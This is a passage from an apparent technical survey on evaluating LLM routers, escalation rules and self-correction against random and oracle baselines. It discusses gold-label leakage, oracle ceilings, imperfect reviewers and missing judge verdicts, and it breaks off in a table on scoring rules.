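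Wang and colleagues describe this control as restricting the baseline to models each router could use, but for Nadir the control matches only the date. Nadir offered four Claude models and no GPT models, so its customers couldn't have built the GPT-5.6 mix in it. But they could have built it elsewhere, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to buy a router.

### Why the choice of models matters more than the rule

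A router can lose to this baseline because it has the wrong models or because it chooses badly between them. Suppose a router has two models, one that is right 60 percent of the time for 1 cent a question and one that is right 70 percent of the time for 10 cents. It sends half the questions to each and gets 68 percent right, 3 points more than a random split would. If a competitor sells a model that is right 75 percent of the time for 3 cents, the router loses to it by 7 points despite choosing between its own models better than chance.

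Wang and colleagues conclude that when a commercial router loses, the choice of models is the more likely reason. Their best evidence is a simulated router that is given the difficulty of each query, measured by how many of the 26 models fail it. Even when they chose this router's models and cut-offs using the test queries themselves, two models were never more than 1 point worse than any larger set.

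The company also built its own router, which estimates difficulty from the internal activations of a small language model and sends harder queries to Opus and the rest to Gemini. When tested on a category of queries excluded from its training, it scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below random routing at three budgets, which is within noise. The study is more credible because the company reports that its own router doesn't beat the baseline either.

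Several commercial routers choose from long lists of models, many of which are more expensive and less accurate than another available model. OrcaRouter spread the 800 queries over 96 models, including some that no longer worked, and had the lowest accuracy of all the routers. Nadir's list was too short, and neither of its two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, was good value.

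The study's evidence about the rules themselves is less direct. Isolating a rule would require shuffling the router's own picks among the queries, as in the permutation test described earlier. Wang and colleagues instead measured how well the picks track difficulty. They counted how often the harder query got the stronger model, among all pairs of queries that differed in both difficulty and the strength of the chosen model. The best setting on this measure reached only 59 percent, where 50 percent would mean no relationship. Most of the routers seem to respond to the type of query instead, sending nearly everything from one source to the same model. Five settings even tended to pick cheaper models for queries with longer answers, although those queries are harder on average.

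### Benchmarks that use other baselines

Many studies of routers don't include a budget-matched random baseline, so their results don't directly show whether a router beats random routing at the same budget. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods using 21 datasets and 33 models. Several recent methods, including OpenRouter's commercial router, were no more accurate than the best single model and didn't reliably save money at the same accuracy. *LLMRouterBench* identifies the best single model with hindsight, which makes that model a demanding baseline.

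A router can be less accurate than the best model and still beat random routing at the same cost. Suppose the cheap model is right 60 percent of the time for 1 cent and the best model is right 90 percent of the time for 10 cents. A router that gets 84 percent right for 5.5 cents is 6 points below the best model, but 9 points above a random mix of the two models at the same cost, which gets 75 percent right.

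*LLMRouterBench* includes a random router, which picks uniformly from the candidates and serves as a lower bound. In half of the study, the 20 candidates all have about seven billion parameters and should cost roughly the same to run, so a uniform draw is a reasonable match for the other routers' budgets. The test queries include 410 that at most three of the 20 models could answer. A uniform draw would get at most 15 percent of these right, while two of the leading routers got 24.6 and 23.2 percent. This suggests that they have some skill on hard queries, though not much.

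*RouterEval* (2025) also uses a uniform random baseline, which draws from ten models. A simple linear router beat this baseline by 8 to 18 points on four benchmarks. That lead is large next to the commercial results, but a router could gain much of it just by avoiding the weak models.

*The Routing Plateau* compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks without a random baseline. The five best methods differ in accuracy by an average of only 0.22 points, and one of them is a nearest-neighbour method, which picks whichever model did best on similar past queries. The paper's explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, and little about which model suits a particular query. If so, random routing that used each model as often as the router does would probably be almost as accurate, but this would need to be tested. Training on ten times as many queries, with larger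 text encoders and fine-tuning, raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of only 1.24 points.

### Rules that choose between the same options as the baseline

Evidence is cleaner when the rule and the baseline choose between the same options, because any difference must come from the rule. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) mainly studies what can be learned about users from routing logs, but it also tests two open routers on 36,497 ROUTERBENCH prompts. Each router chooses between a strong and a weak model, and the random baseline sends the same share of prompts to the strong model as the router does. RouteLLM scored 1.30 points below random routing, and notdiamond-0001 scored 1.09 points above it.

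Chen gives no intervals for these differences, but the formula from the previous section limits their width. The values $(e_i-f)g_i$ can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with this many independent prompts a 95 percent interval is at most about ±0.5 points. Both differences are therefore too large to be sampling error. If RouteLLM escalated about half the prompts, as in Chen's main setting, the ones it escalated gained about 5 points less from the strong model than the others would have. This may be because RouteLLM learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers, while most of the benchmark measures correctness.

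Escalating when a judge seems unsure can fail too. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and pick the highest. A natural rule is to escalate the prompts with the smallest margin between the two highest scores. In this simulation, an escalated prompt gets the response that is best according to the gold labels. The table shows the average quality of the chosen responses on a scale from 0 to 1:

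| Share escalated | Random | Smallest margin | Margin and average score | Best possible choice of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.814 |
| 25% | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.834 |
| 50% | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.845 |

Choosing prompts by the margin is barely better than choosing them at random, although a better choice of prompts could have helped considerably. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and in a sample of 500 prompts, two or more responses tied for the top score on 99 percent of them. The margin is therefore zero for nearly every prompt and can't rank them. Where the margin does vary, the judge is right slightly more often when it is larger, but the judge's mistakes also tend to be worse, and the two effects roughly cancel. Adding the judge's average score for the four responses, which is lower for prompts where all of them are poor, helps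 a little.

Escalation worked better when Landesberg asked the judge for a 95 percent interval around each score and escalated the prompts with the widest intervals. At a 25 percent budget, quality on 500 prompts reached 0.808, compared with 0.798 for random choice and 0.836 for the best possible choice. This was about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice, and the share was similar on 150 held-out prompts. Asking for intervals roughly doubles the judge's output, which isn't counted in the budget. The extra output hardly matters if prompts are escalated to a paid expert, but it could erase the gain if they go to a slightly better model.

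Letting the most confident of several AI agents speak next, the rule that Jiang and colleagues tested, costs about the same as picking the speaker at random. The table shows how often the chosen agent's answer was correct in four settings, along with the AUROC of confidence as a predictor of correctness:

| Agents and subject | Most confident agent | Random agent | Difference in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
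| gpt-oss-120b, mathematics | 49.7% | 49.0% | +0.7 | 0.721 |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 53.2% | 56.9% | −3.7 | 0.637 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 39.9% | 45.5% | −5.6 | 0.537 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 36.2% | 47.4% | −11.2 | 0.440 |

The last row is easy to explain, since an AUROC below 0.5 means Gemma tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The second row is more surprising, because confidence predicted correctness fairly well and the rule still lost. Jiang and colleagues give no intervals for the differences, and the second row has the fewest answers (2,912, compared with 23,391 in the first), so the loss there could partly be noise.

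Another, more general explanation is that AUROC compares answers to different questions, while the rule has to choose between answers to the same question. If agents are simply more confident on easy questions, AUROC will be high but the rule will gain nothing. For example, a learned router in the first setting predicted correctness much better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.806, but picked a correct answer only 49.9 percent of the time. Its most useful input was the number of rounds the discussion had lasted, which is the same for every agent at any given moment.

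An evaluator should therefore test a signal on the decision it will be used for. Knowing which questions are hard may help decide when to call a larger model, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

### The dispute over realised cost

Wang and colleagues themselves argue that random routing at matched cost is the wrong standard for these comparisons, because it penalises routers for doing what users want. Their argument has two parts, one about difficulty and one about price.

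Most people would expect a good router to send the hardest queries to the strongest model. But the strong model helps most on queries of medium difficulty, because both models usually succeed on easy ones and both usually fail on the hardest. In the Rasch model, a standard model of test results, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a query of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta-d)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The gain from escalating a query is

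$$\sigma(\theta_{\text{strong}}-d)-\sigma(\theta_{\text{weak}}-d)$$

If the stronger model has an ability of 2 and the weaker model an ability of 0, escalation raises the chance of a correct answer by 46 points at a difficulty of 1, but only by 4 points at a difficulty of 5 or −3. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired Opus with gpt-oss-20b, a much weaker model. They ranked the queries by difficulty and found that escalating the second-hardest fifth gave 6.3 points (±3.0) more accuracy than escalating the hardest fifth.

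The hardest queries also tend to have the longest answers, which cost the most. Escalating the hardest fifth gave about 61 percent accuracy and cost roughly $69 per thousand queries. Escalating the fifth with the shortest answers gave 59.5 percent for $1.03. By interpolation, escalating a random fifth would also give about 61 percent but cost only about $28. A router that knows exactly which queries are hardest therefore does about as well as a random draw with the same number of escalations, and loses to one with the same realised cost:

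| Budget per 1,000 queries | Random mix of gpt-oss-20b and Opus | Router that knows difficulty, compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 57.4% | −1.9 ± 0.2 points |
| $20 | 59.3% | −3.8 ± 0.5 points |
| $40 | 63.2% | −6.4 ± 1.1 points |

Wang and colleagues propose two main changes to how evaluators score routers. First, they would charge each answer at its model's average cost, because a router chooses the model but not the length of the answer. Second, they would divide the queries into a hard band, which at least half the models fail, and an easy band. A router should then escalate as much of the hard band as possible and get high accuracy at low cost on the easy band. They also recommend testing predictions of difficulty within each data source, so that a router gets no credit for merely recognising the source.

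Wang and colleagues openly base the hard band on a value judgement. When no model can solve a query, ordinary scoring does not distinguish a cheap failure from an expensive one, but they believe users would rather have the stronger model try. They treat this change as optional for readers who disagree, as a company paying for thousands of failed attempts might. Because the measure rewards escalation itself, a router can also score well on the hard band without answering any more queries correctly. On that band, Opus was 7.2 points more accurate than Gemini, but with an interval of ±7.6 points.

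The case for average costs is stronger, but not conclusive. Customers pay the realised cost, so escalating queries with short answers does save money if every correct answer is worth the same. That assumption seems doubtful when a test mixes trivia questions with spreadsheet tasks, because a correct spreadsheet answer takes longer and is probably worth more. Evaluators can compute both versions from the same stored answers, which is worthwhile because the choice can reverse a finding. A router that assigned each data source to one model beat random routing at the two lowest budgets under realised costs, but tied or lost under average costs.

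The dispute doesn't change the result for most of the commercial routers, however. Their choices barely track difficulty, so they didn't lose by spending too much on hard queries. The Gemini and Opus baseline varies by only 1.6 points between its cheapest and most expensive mixes, and 12 of the 14 settings trail it by more than that. Those 12 would still trail after repricing unless it made them cheaper than Gemini alone.

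### What a loss to random routing means

If a routing rule loses to a mix of two well-chosen models, customers had a simpler and better option for those queries at that time. The loss doesn't show that the rule is useless or that routing can't work in general. When a cheap model is nearly as good as the best one, even an excellent rule has little to gain, and a test with that pair will show little difference between good and bad rules. If the next generation of cheap models is further behind the best model, the same rule could be much more useful.

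The test may also differ from how routers are used in practice. Wang and colleagues used single questions in English, mostly from public benchmarks, and generated each answer once. Some of the routers were designed for other purposes. OpenRouter's router picks the models that OpenRouter users choose most often for similar tasks, and vLLM Semantic Router has no mechanism for saving money. *Who Routes the Router* argues that a narrow range of tasks, an unbalanced set of models or an oversimplified metric can make an evaluation of routers misleading.

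Routing tends to do better when the models have different strengths. *Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeRouterBench, which has about 10,000 coding tasks with scores for eight models. A lookup table that sends each type of task to the model with the best record on it scored 47.5 percent on 2,919 test tasks. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 42.9 percent on the tasks used to build the table. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but if the gap holds, the table would beat every random mix of the eight models.

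A more elaborate router did little better than the table. When Zhou and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose a model from the task alone, it scored 41.4 percent. Given the same statistics as the table, it scored 47.7 percent, 0.2 points more than the table. They conclude that routers lack information more than reasoning ability. But their figures for performance per dollar imply that the router with these statistics cost about $28 in total, compared with $13 for the table.

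Wang and colleagues found little specialisation among recent general-purpose models, although in an older set of 13 models, routing by data source did better than routing by difficulty. Both findings could be right, since models may differ on coding tasks in ways that don't show up across a broad mix of queries. A buyer would need to check for specialisation on their own queries.

Another promising approach is to look at an attempted answer before deciding whether to escalate. The judge's intervals in Landesberg's study are one example. Another is the rule from Pishehvar and colleagues that escalates when a small model's answers disagree. It still beat random routing when the extra answers counted toward its budget. *The Routing Plateau* suggests giving routers part of a model's output, because the query alone may not reveal which model will succeed. But the confident Gemma agents showed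 that looking at attempts isn't enough by itself, so each new signal needs its own comparison with a random draw.

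## Gold labels used in place of a real decision

Comparing a routing rule with random routing requires real results from the costlier option. Because these can be expensive to get, an evaluator may be tempted to use gold labels instead, which inflates the score of every policy that uses that option.

### The correction to JuryProbe

Zhou and Lin made this mistake in an earlier version of their analysis, on the Self-Contained Contradiction family, the control on which the panel was never high-risk. They reported that JuryProbe accepted 1.3 percent of the corrupted claims there, and that giving the judges a reference for every claim would reduce this to zero. The zero came from a simulation that used each claim's gold label in place of the judges' actual decisions.

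They later ran the three judges with references on all 600 claims. The false-accept rate averaged 0.138 over the ten test sets, about ten times the rate without references. In total, the judges accepted 42 of the 300 corrupted claims. Without references, the panel had accepted only four corrupted claims across all the test sets, so the same judges had correctly rejected nearly all of the 42 before they were given references.

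The reason is how Zhou and Lin built the control. They appended to true claims a statement that is false by logic or arithmetic alone, such as an impossible order of years or a wrong sum. An invented example is "Pacific Rim came out on July 12, 2013, which was three years before 2010." Without a reference, the judges have to decide whether the claim contains any factual error, and the impossible order of years is one. With a reference, they have to decide whether the claim is "fully consistent with the Reference", and the prompt equates "false" with contradicting it. The reference has the release date but nothing about 2010, so it doesn't contradict the addition, and a judge that follows the instructions literally can answer "true".

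A simulation with gold labels can't reveal a problem like this, because copying the gold label gives a false-accept rate of zero and a true-accept rate of one on any set of claims, whatever the judges, prompt or references. In the Number and Entity families, the real judges with references had the same rates, so the simulated zero looked like the measured results beside it. That may be why nobody questioned it at first.

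### What the correction changed

The wrong figure had supported a general conclusion, that if references are free, the best policy is to use one for every claim. The table shows what each policy accepts in a control test set of 150 clean and 150 corrupted claims, calculated from the published rates:

| Policy | Clean claims accepted | Corrupted claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone (JuryProbe's choice here) | 83 | 2 |
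| Reference for every claim, simulated with gold labels | 150 | 0 |
| Reference for every claim, real verdicts | 150 | 21 |

In the simulation, references improve both columns. In reality, they gain 67 true accepts at the price of 19 more false ones. Let $v$ be the value of a true accept, $c$ the cost of a false accept and $r$ the price of a reference. When half the claims are corrupted, leaving the panel alone is the better policy if

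$$r > 0.224\,v - 0.063\,c$$

With the simulated zero, the condition would have been $r > 0.224\,v + 0.0065\,c$, which can never hold when references are free. The correction reversed the sign of the last term, so using a reference for every control claim is now the worse policy, even when references are free, if the harm from a false accept is more than about 3.6 times the value of a true accept. Zhou and Lin have limited their original conclusion to the Number and Entity families.

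Rechecking only the accepted claims avoids this failure, because a second verdict can remove a claim from the accepted set but can't add one. It has a different weakness, which gold labels would also have hidden. On SciFact, the set of scientific claims, the panel accepts 40 of 190 false claims and 113 of 190 true ones. The table shows how many of these remain after a recheck:

| Source of the second decision | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
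|---|---|---|
| Gold label (calculated) | 0 | 113 |
| Judges with the published abstract | 3 | 96 |
| Judges with the benchmark's own evidence passage | 5 | 91 |
| Judges with one sentence from a keyword search | 3 | 56 |

The real judges remove most of the false claims, but with poor references they also reject half of the true claims that the panel had accepted, whereas an oracle would have kept all of those true claims.

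Zhou and Lin now state that none of their policy results uses gold labels in place of verdicts. They report no results on FEVER-Refutes for policies that need trusted references, because the dataset has none. Leaving a gap in the table is the right choice when nobody has run the judges.

### Stopping rules that knew the answer

A well-known earlier case comes from research on self-correction, in which a language model reviews its own answer and then tries again. Several papers had reported large gains from this, including about 15 percentage points on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option commonsense questions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced such gains to the rule for when to stop. After each attempt, the script compared the answer with the gold label and had the model try again only if the answer was wrong.

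The model never sees the gold label under this rule, but the label still raises its score. A correct answer is safe from further changes, while a wrong one gets another chance, so accuracy can only rise. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with at most two rounds of correction, first with this rule and then without it. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Label stops the loop | No label |
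|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain becomes a loss without the gold label. The fall to 41.8 percent on CommonSenseQA is extreme, and the prompt probably contributed to it. Huang and colleagues instructed the model to find problems with its previous answer, which suggests that there are some, and the dataset's wrong options are often plausible. They tried several other prompts on GSM8K, and none improved on the first answer.

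They also calculated how well random guessing would do with the same stopping rule. GPT-3.5's first answer is wrong on 24.2 percent of the questions. For these, a guesser picks one of the four remaining options and is right a quarter of the time. If that fails, it picks one of the last three and is right a third of the time. Two rounds therefore fix half of the wrong answers:

$$75.8 + 24.2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13\right) = 75.8 + 24.2\times 0.5 = 87.9$$

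This is a calculation, not an experiment. For questions with $m$ options, a first accuracy of $x$ and $r$ rounds, the general result is $x + (1-x)\,r/(m-1)$, so four rounds of guessing would bring any model to 100 percent on CommonSenseQA. (The recurrence printed in the paper, taken literally, gives 85.5 after two rounds, but the paper's table has 87.9.)

Guessing would have provided 12.1 of the 13.9 points that GPT-3.5 seemed to gain from self-correction. GPT-3.5 fixed 57 percent of about 295 wrong answers, slightly more than the 50 percent expected from guessing, which has a standard error of about 3 points. GPT-4 did much worse than chance, fixing only about 7 of 36 wrong answers. It reached 85.5 percent accuracy with self-correction, while guessing would have reached 91.0 percent. GPT-4 may often have repeated its first answer, which the guesser never does.

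A stopping rule that uses correctness is legitimate if the same information will be available in real use. A programmer who has unit tests can let a model rewrite its code until the tests pass, so an evaluation of that use can also stop when they pass. Someone who asks a model to solve a mathematics problem usually has no answer to check against, so the stopping rule in an evaluation of that use can't rely on one either.

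### One bit of feedback

When an experiment tells a model whether its answer was right, it is useful to compare the model with a guesser that has the same feedback. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (July 2026), Tao, Friedland and colleagues told five models whether their first answer to each of 709 four-option questions was correct, then let them revise it. This feedback provides one bit per question. A model that drops its first answer and guesses at random among the other three would fix 33.3 percent of its wrong answers.

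The next table shows four of the five models. The guessing column is a calculation that keeps every correct first answer and adds a third of the wrong ones:

| Model | First answer | Revision without feedback | Revision with feedback | Guessing with feedback | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 83.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 85.1% | 16.8% |
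| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 79.1% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 37.2% |

Feedback helped all four models, but each still did worse than a guesser would have. Claude fixed more wrong answers than a guesser would have, but it also changed 2.7 percent of its correct answers after being told they were correct. Llama scored 5.9 points higher with feedback than with unaided revision, but 1.9 of those points only made up for what it had lost through unaided revision.

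DeepSeek-R1, the fifth model, fixed 41.3 percent of its wrong answers. Tao and colleagues conclude that R1 and Claude can genuinely correct errors when told about them. The evidence for this is thin, because R1 had only about 37 wrong answers and Claude about 121. They repeated the experiment ten times, which reduces the noise from run to run but not the uncertainty from having so few questions. The standard errors could be as large as 8 points for R1 and 4 for Claude, about the same as their leads over guessing. All five models are also old, so the percentages matter less than the control, which can be used with any model.

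### Ceilings and the luck inside them

A result computed with gold labels is useful for showing how much a better decision could achieve. It is a *ceiling*, like the result for the best possible choice of prompts in Landesberg's study of escalation. An evaluator should label it as a ceiling, state what information the oracle uses, and keep it out of any ranking of real policies.

Even a properly labelled ceiling can be much higher than any router could reach. Suppose two models each have a 50 percent chance of answering any question correctly. Choosing between them can't help, so the true ceiling for a router is 50 percent. But if an evaluator runs each model once per question and picks whichever was right, the apparent ceiling is 75 percent. The higher of the two observed success rates averages 64 percent with four runs per model, and still 57 percent with sixteen. This is the same bias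 that makes the best threshold on a test set look too good, but here the evaluator picks a winner separately for every question.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban published a test for this in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (September 2026). They trained five copies of a vision-language model on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and recorded 16 answers from each copy to each of 240 test problems. They counted a problem as covered if a copy was right at least 10 percent of the time, which takes two correct answers out of 16. Picking the best copy for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy did, which made the copies look as if they had specialised in different problems.

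The test uses only the stored answers:

1. For each problem, pool the 80 outcomes from all five copies.
2. Deal them at random into five groups of 16.
3. Treat each group as a model and recompute the gap between the best choice for each problem and the best single model.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and compare the results with the real gap.

The random groups differ only by luck, yet their average gap was 9.6 points, 85 percent of the real gap of 11.3 points. In 7.4 percent of the random groupings, the gap was at least as large as the real one, so the evidence for specialisation falls short of the usual significance level. When the researchers used eight answers to pick a copy and the other eight to score it, the real gap shrank to 2.0 points.

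The remaining 1.7 points are not an estimate of the true gap, because in simulations with a true gap of 5.2 points, the observed gap exceeded the random average by only 1.3 points. The test detected that difference only half the time, so the results from 16 answers per copy are compatible with both no specialisation and a useful amount of it. Using 64 fresh answers per copy raises the detection rate in that simulation to 90 percent. With that many answers, the observed gap was 5.8 points and the random average was 4.7 (p = 0.12). A true gap of 5 points now looks less likely, though a smaller one is still possible.

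The test does find specialisation when there is enough of it. The researchers trained one model for longer on geometry and another on MathVista, a broader set of visual mathematics problems. The gap was then 5.4 points, compared with a random average of 3.2, and none of the 2,000 deals reached it. Even so, no router they tried could use it at the 10 percent threshold. A router's gain over the best single model is

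$$G - D\,e$$

where $G$ is the gap, $D$ is the share of problems that some models cover and others don't, and $e$ is the share of those on which the router picks a model that fails. Here $G$ was 5.4 points and $D$ was 13.0 percent, so a router had to keep $e$ below 42 percent. One that sent each problem to the model trained on its dataset had an $e$ of 49 percent and lost about 1 point. When a problem counted as covered only at a success rate of 70 percent, the same router gained 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 4.0.

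### One pick or any correct answer

Many routing benchmarks credit the oracle if any model's recorded answer was right. A router that picks a single model gets only one answer, so this oracle also has more attempts. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two quantities. If model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_{im}$, the ceiling for a router that commits to one model is

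$$R_i = \max_m p_{im}$$

and the probability that at least one model is right, if their answers are independent, is

$$U_i = 1-\prod_m (1-p_{im})$$

For ten models that are each right 10 percent of the time, $R_i$ is 0.1 and $U_i$ is 0.651. No way of choosing among these models in advance would get more than 10 percent right.

Unless the models succeed independently of each other, their success rates alone don't determine how often at least one is right. For two models that are each right half the time, that figure could be anywhere from 50 percent, if they always succeed together, to 100 percent, if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. An evaluator who reports this kind of ceiling therefore has to state how the models' answers were sampled.

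Chen measured the difference with 11 open models and 30 stored answers per model and question:

| Benchmark | Best single pick | At least one right | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.98% | 99.35% | 0.37 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 87.71% | 91.26% | 3.54 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.69% | 87.79% | 5.10 |

These differences are much smaller than in the example with ten weak models. On most questions, at least one model was right all 30 times, so extra attempts couldn't improve the result. The models also ran at a low temperature, which makes their answers vary little, and the differences would probably be larger at a higher one. The measured differences may also be somewhat too low, because the best single pick is the highest of 11 noisy rates and so tends to be overestimated. In a benchmark that stores only one answer per model, the two ceilings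 are identical by construction.

Repeated sampling doesn't settle the matter if a model gives the same answer every time. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small open models once per question, with settings that remove randomness. The "seven guessers" column below is a calculation. It assumes that one model performs as well as the best one did and that seven others pick among four options at random:

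| Benchmark | Best single model | At least one of eight right | Best model plus seven guessers | Share of the gap that the best router recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 98.3% | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 95.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 7.5% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 86.0% | – | 7.5% |

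Seven models guessing at random among four options would get at least one right answer on 87 percent of the questions that the best model misses, since $1-0.75^7 = 0.87$. On all three multiple-choice benchmarks, such guessing would produce a larger gap than the real models did. This doesn't prove that the real models were guessing, but it shows that a 30-point gap can arise by luck alone. On GSM8K, where the answer is a number, guessing would hardly help, so the 20-point gap is better evidence that the models can solve different problems. The best router still recovered very little of that gap.

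Shihab and colleagues prove that the estimates of these gaps are slightly too small on average. The share of questions that at least one model gets right is an unbiased estimate, but the accuracy of the best single model is too high on average because the evaluator picks that model on the same data. The gaps are overestimates only when readers treat them as the gain that a router could achieve.

Picking the best model on the test data also makes the usual confidence interval too narrow. For ARC-Challenge, the usual interval for the gap is 6.6 to 13.6 points, but it widens to 1.6 to 18.1 points when adjusted for the choice among eight models. A similarly adjusted interval for the best of eleven policies, three of them learned routers, included zero gain on every benchmark.

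### The scorer moves the ceiling too

A ceiling also inherits the mistakes of whatever grades the answers. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, gave 51,689 queries to four Gemma 4 models of different sizes. According to an LLM judge, at least one model fully solved 83.0 percent of them. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, they also compared the models' answer letters with the gold labels, and the accuracy gain from the smallest model to the largest changed considerably:

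| Benchmark | Gain according to the judge | Gain according to answer letters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.9 points | 28.9 points |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 50.7 points | 40.4 points |

On MMLU, the judge often gave less than full marks to answers with the right letter, especially those from the larger models. On MedQA, it gave full marks to some answers from the two largest models that were written confidently but ended in the wrong letter. Length limits also cut off 65 percent of the MMLU responses and 57 percent of the MedQA responses, which can make a solvable question look unsolvable.

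Garg and Sagtani conclude that estimates of what routing could gain are substantially inflated, but in their own MMLU results the judge underestimated the gain. They also compare the 3.0 percent of MedQA questions that no model solved according to the judge with about 16.7 percent from the answer letters. The two aren't comparable, because the second figure is the error rate of the largest model alone. A ceiling therefore needs a named scorer as well as a named oracle, and it is worth checking a sample of the scorer's verdicts before building a router to close the gap.

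### Reviewers who never make mistakes

When the more expensive option is a person, evaluators often assume that the person is always right. Zhou and Lin had to correct the same substitution, except that their gold labels stood in for judges rather than a human reviewer. Landesberg likewise assumed in simulation that escalation always finds the best response. The comparison between rules is still informative because all of them had the same advantage, but the quality figures are upper bounds.

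Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, measured how much the assumption matters. Their model predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day, which can harm salmon. It is right on 92.7 percent of 1,208 test days, and their rule sends 44.0 percent of the days to a reviewer. If $A$ is the model's overall accuracy, $f$ the share of days sent for review, $m$ the model's accuracy on those days and $a$ the reviewer's, then the accuracy after review is

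$$A + f(a-m)$$

Review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the same days, where the model's accuracy $m$ is 93.05 percent. With a perfect reviewer, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 95.8 percent. In a simulation, Yu and colleagues found an overall accuracy of 93.6 percent with a reviewer who is right 95 percent of the time, and 91.3 percent with one who is right 90 percent of the time, which is worse than no review.

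However, the rule is meant to minimize cost rather than maximize accuracy. Yu and colleagues set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1, so the rule sends many days for review on which the model is very likely right. With a perfect reviewer, the rule's cost is 0.567 per day, compared with 0.596 for a fully automatic policy that raises the alarm more readily, so the rule seems slightly better.

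That advantage depends almost entirely on the reviewer being perfect. With a reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time, the same rule costs 1.994 per day. A fixed rule's cost rises linearly with the reviewer's error rate, by about 0.048 per percentage point. By this calculation, the automatic policy has the lower cost once the reviewer's accuracy falls below about 99.4 percent. Adjusting the rule for 70 percent accuracy lowers its cost to 1.563, still far above the automatic policy's 0.596.

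These simulated reviewers make mistakes at the same rate on every case. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on difficult cases, and they may make some of the same mistakes as the model. An evaluator should therefore measure $a$ on a sample of the cases the rule escalates, using a more reliable source for the correct answers. If that isn't possible, reporting the break-even accuracy lets readers judge whether their own reviewers are likely to reach it.

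## Missing verdicts and imputed values

Gold labels can also enter a score through individual items. A step that runs as planned may still return no usable verdict for some items, so the scoring script needs a rule for handling them. Filling the gaps with gold labels is the worst choice, but other rules can also bias the score, and evaluators may apply one unknowingly because it is their software's default.

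### Why verdicts go missing

A verdict can be missing because the parser found no readable verdict in the judge's output, the judge refused to answer, the request timed out, or the evaluator never ran the check. Evaluators should count these cases separately because the remedies differ.

Unreadable output can be common. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a pilot in which two judges wrote their verdicts as plain text. About 24 percent of one judge's outputs had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of the other's. The paper traces the failures to a text-generation bug. The main study forced the output into a fixed format, and at least 99.8 percent of each judge's verdicts were valid.

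A faulty parser can also produce verdicts that the judge never gave. In a pilot for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the parser searched each output for the string "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT". It counted 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones, which made a very small model look perfect at trivia. The researchers noticed because they had read transcripts with wrong answers. They had stored every transcript, so they only had to repeat the grading.

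The choice of parser can have a large effect on measured accuracy. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that extracts final answers from a model's output, and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems went from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. The filter with the lower score presumably caused many readable answers to be marked wrong.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges, parses verdicts more strictly than most. Its parser accepts a few listed forms of each verdict and treats ambiguous verdicts, conflicting verdicts and unfilled templates as invalid. It never infers a verdict from free text. The benchmark reports the share of valid verdicts for every judge.

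### Six rules for the same gaps

Suppose that two automated fact-checkers, system A and system B, each check the same 300 claims. System B returns a verdict on every claim and is right on 246, or 82.0 percent. System A returns 270 verdicts, of which 240 are right. A's accuracy depends on what the scoring script does with the other 30:

| Rule | A's accuracy | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
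| Drop the 30 claims | 240/270 = 88.9% | Up if they are harder than the rest, down if they are easier |
| Count them as wrong | 240/300 = 80.0% | Down, unless A would have been wrong on all 30 |
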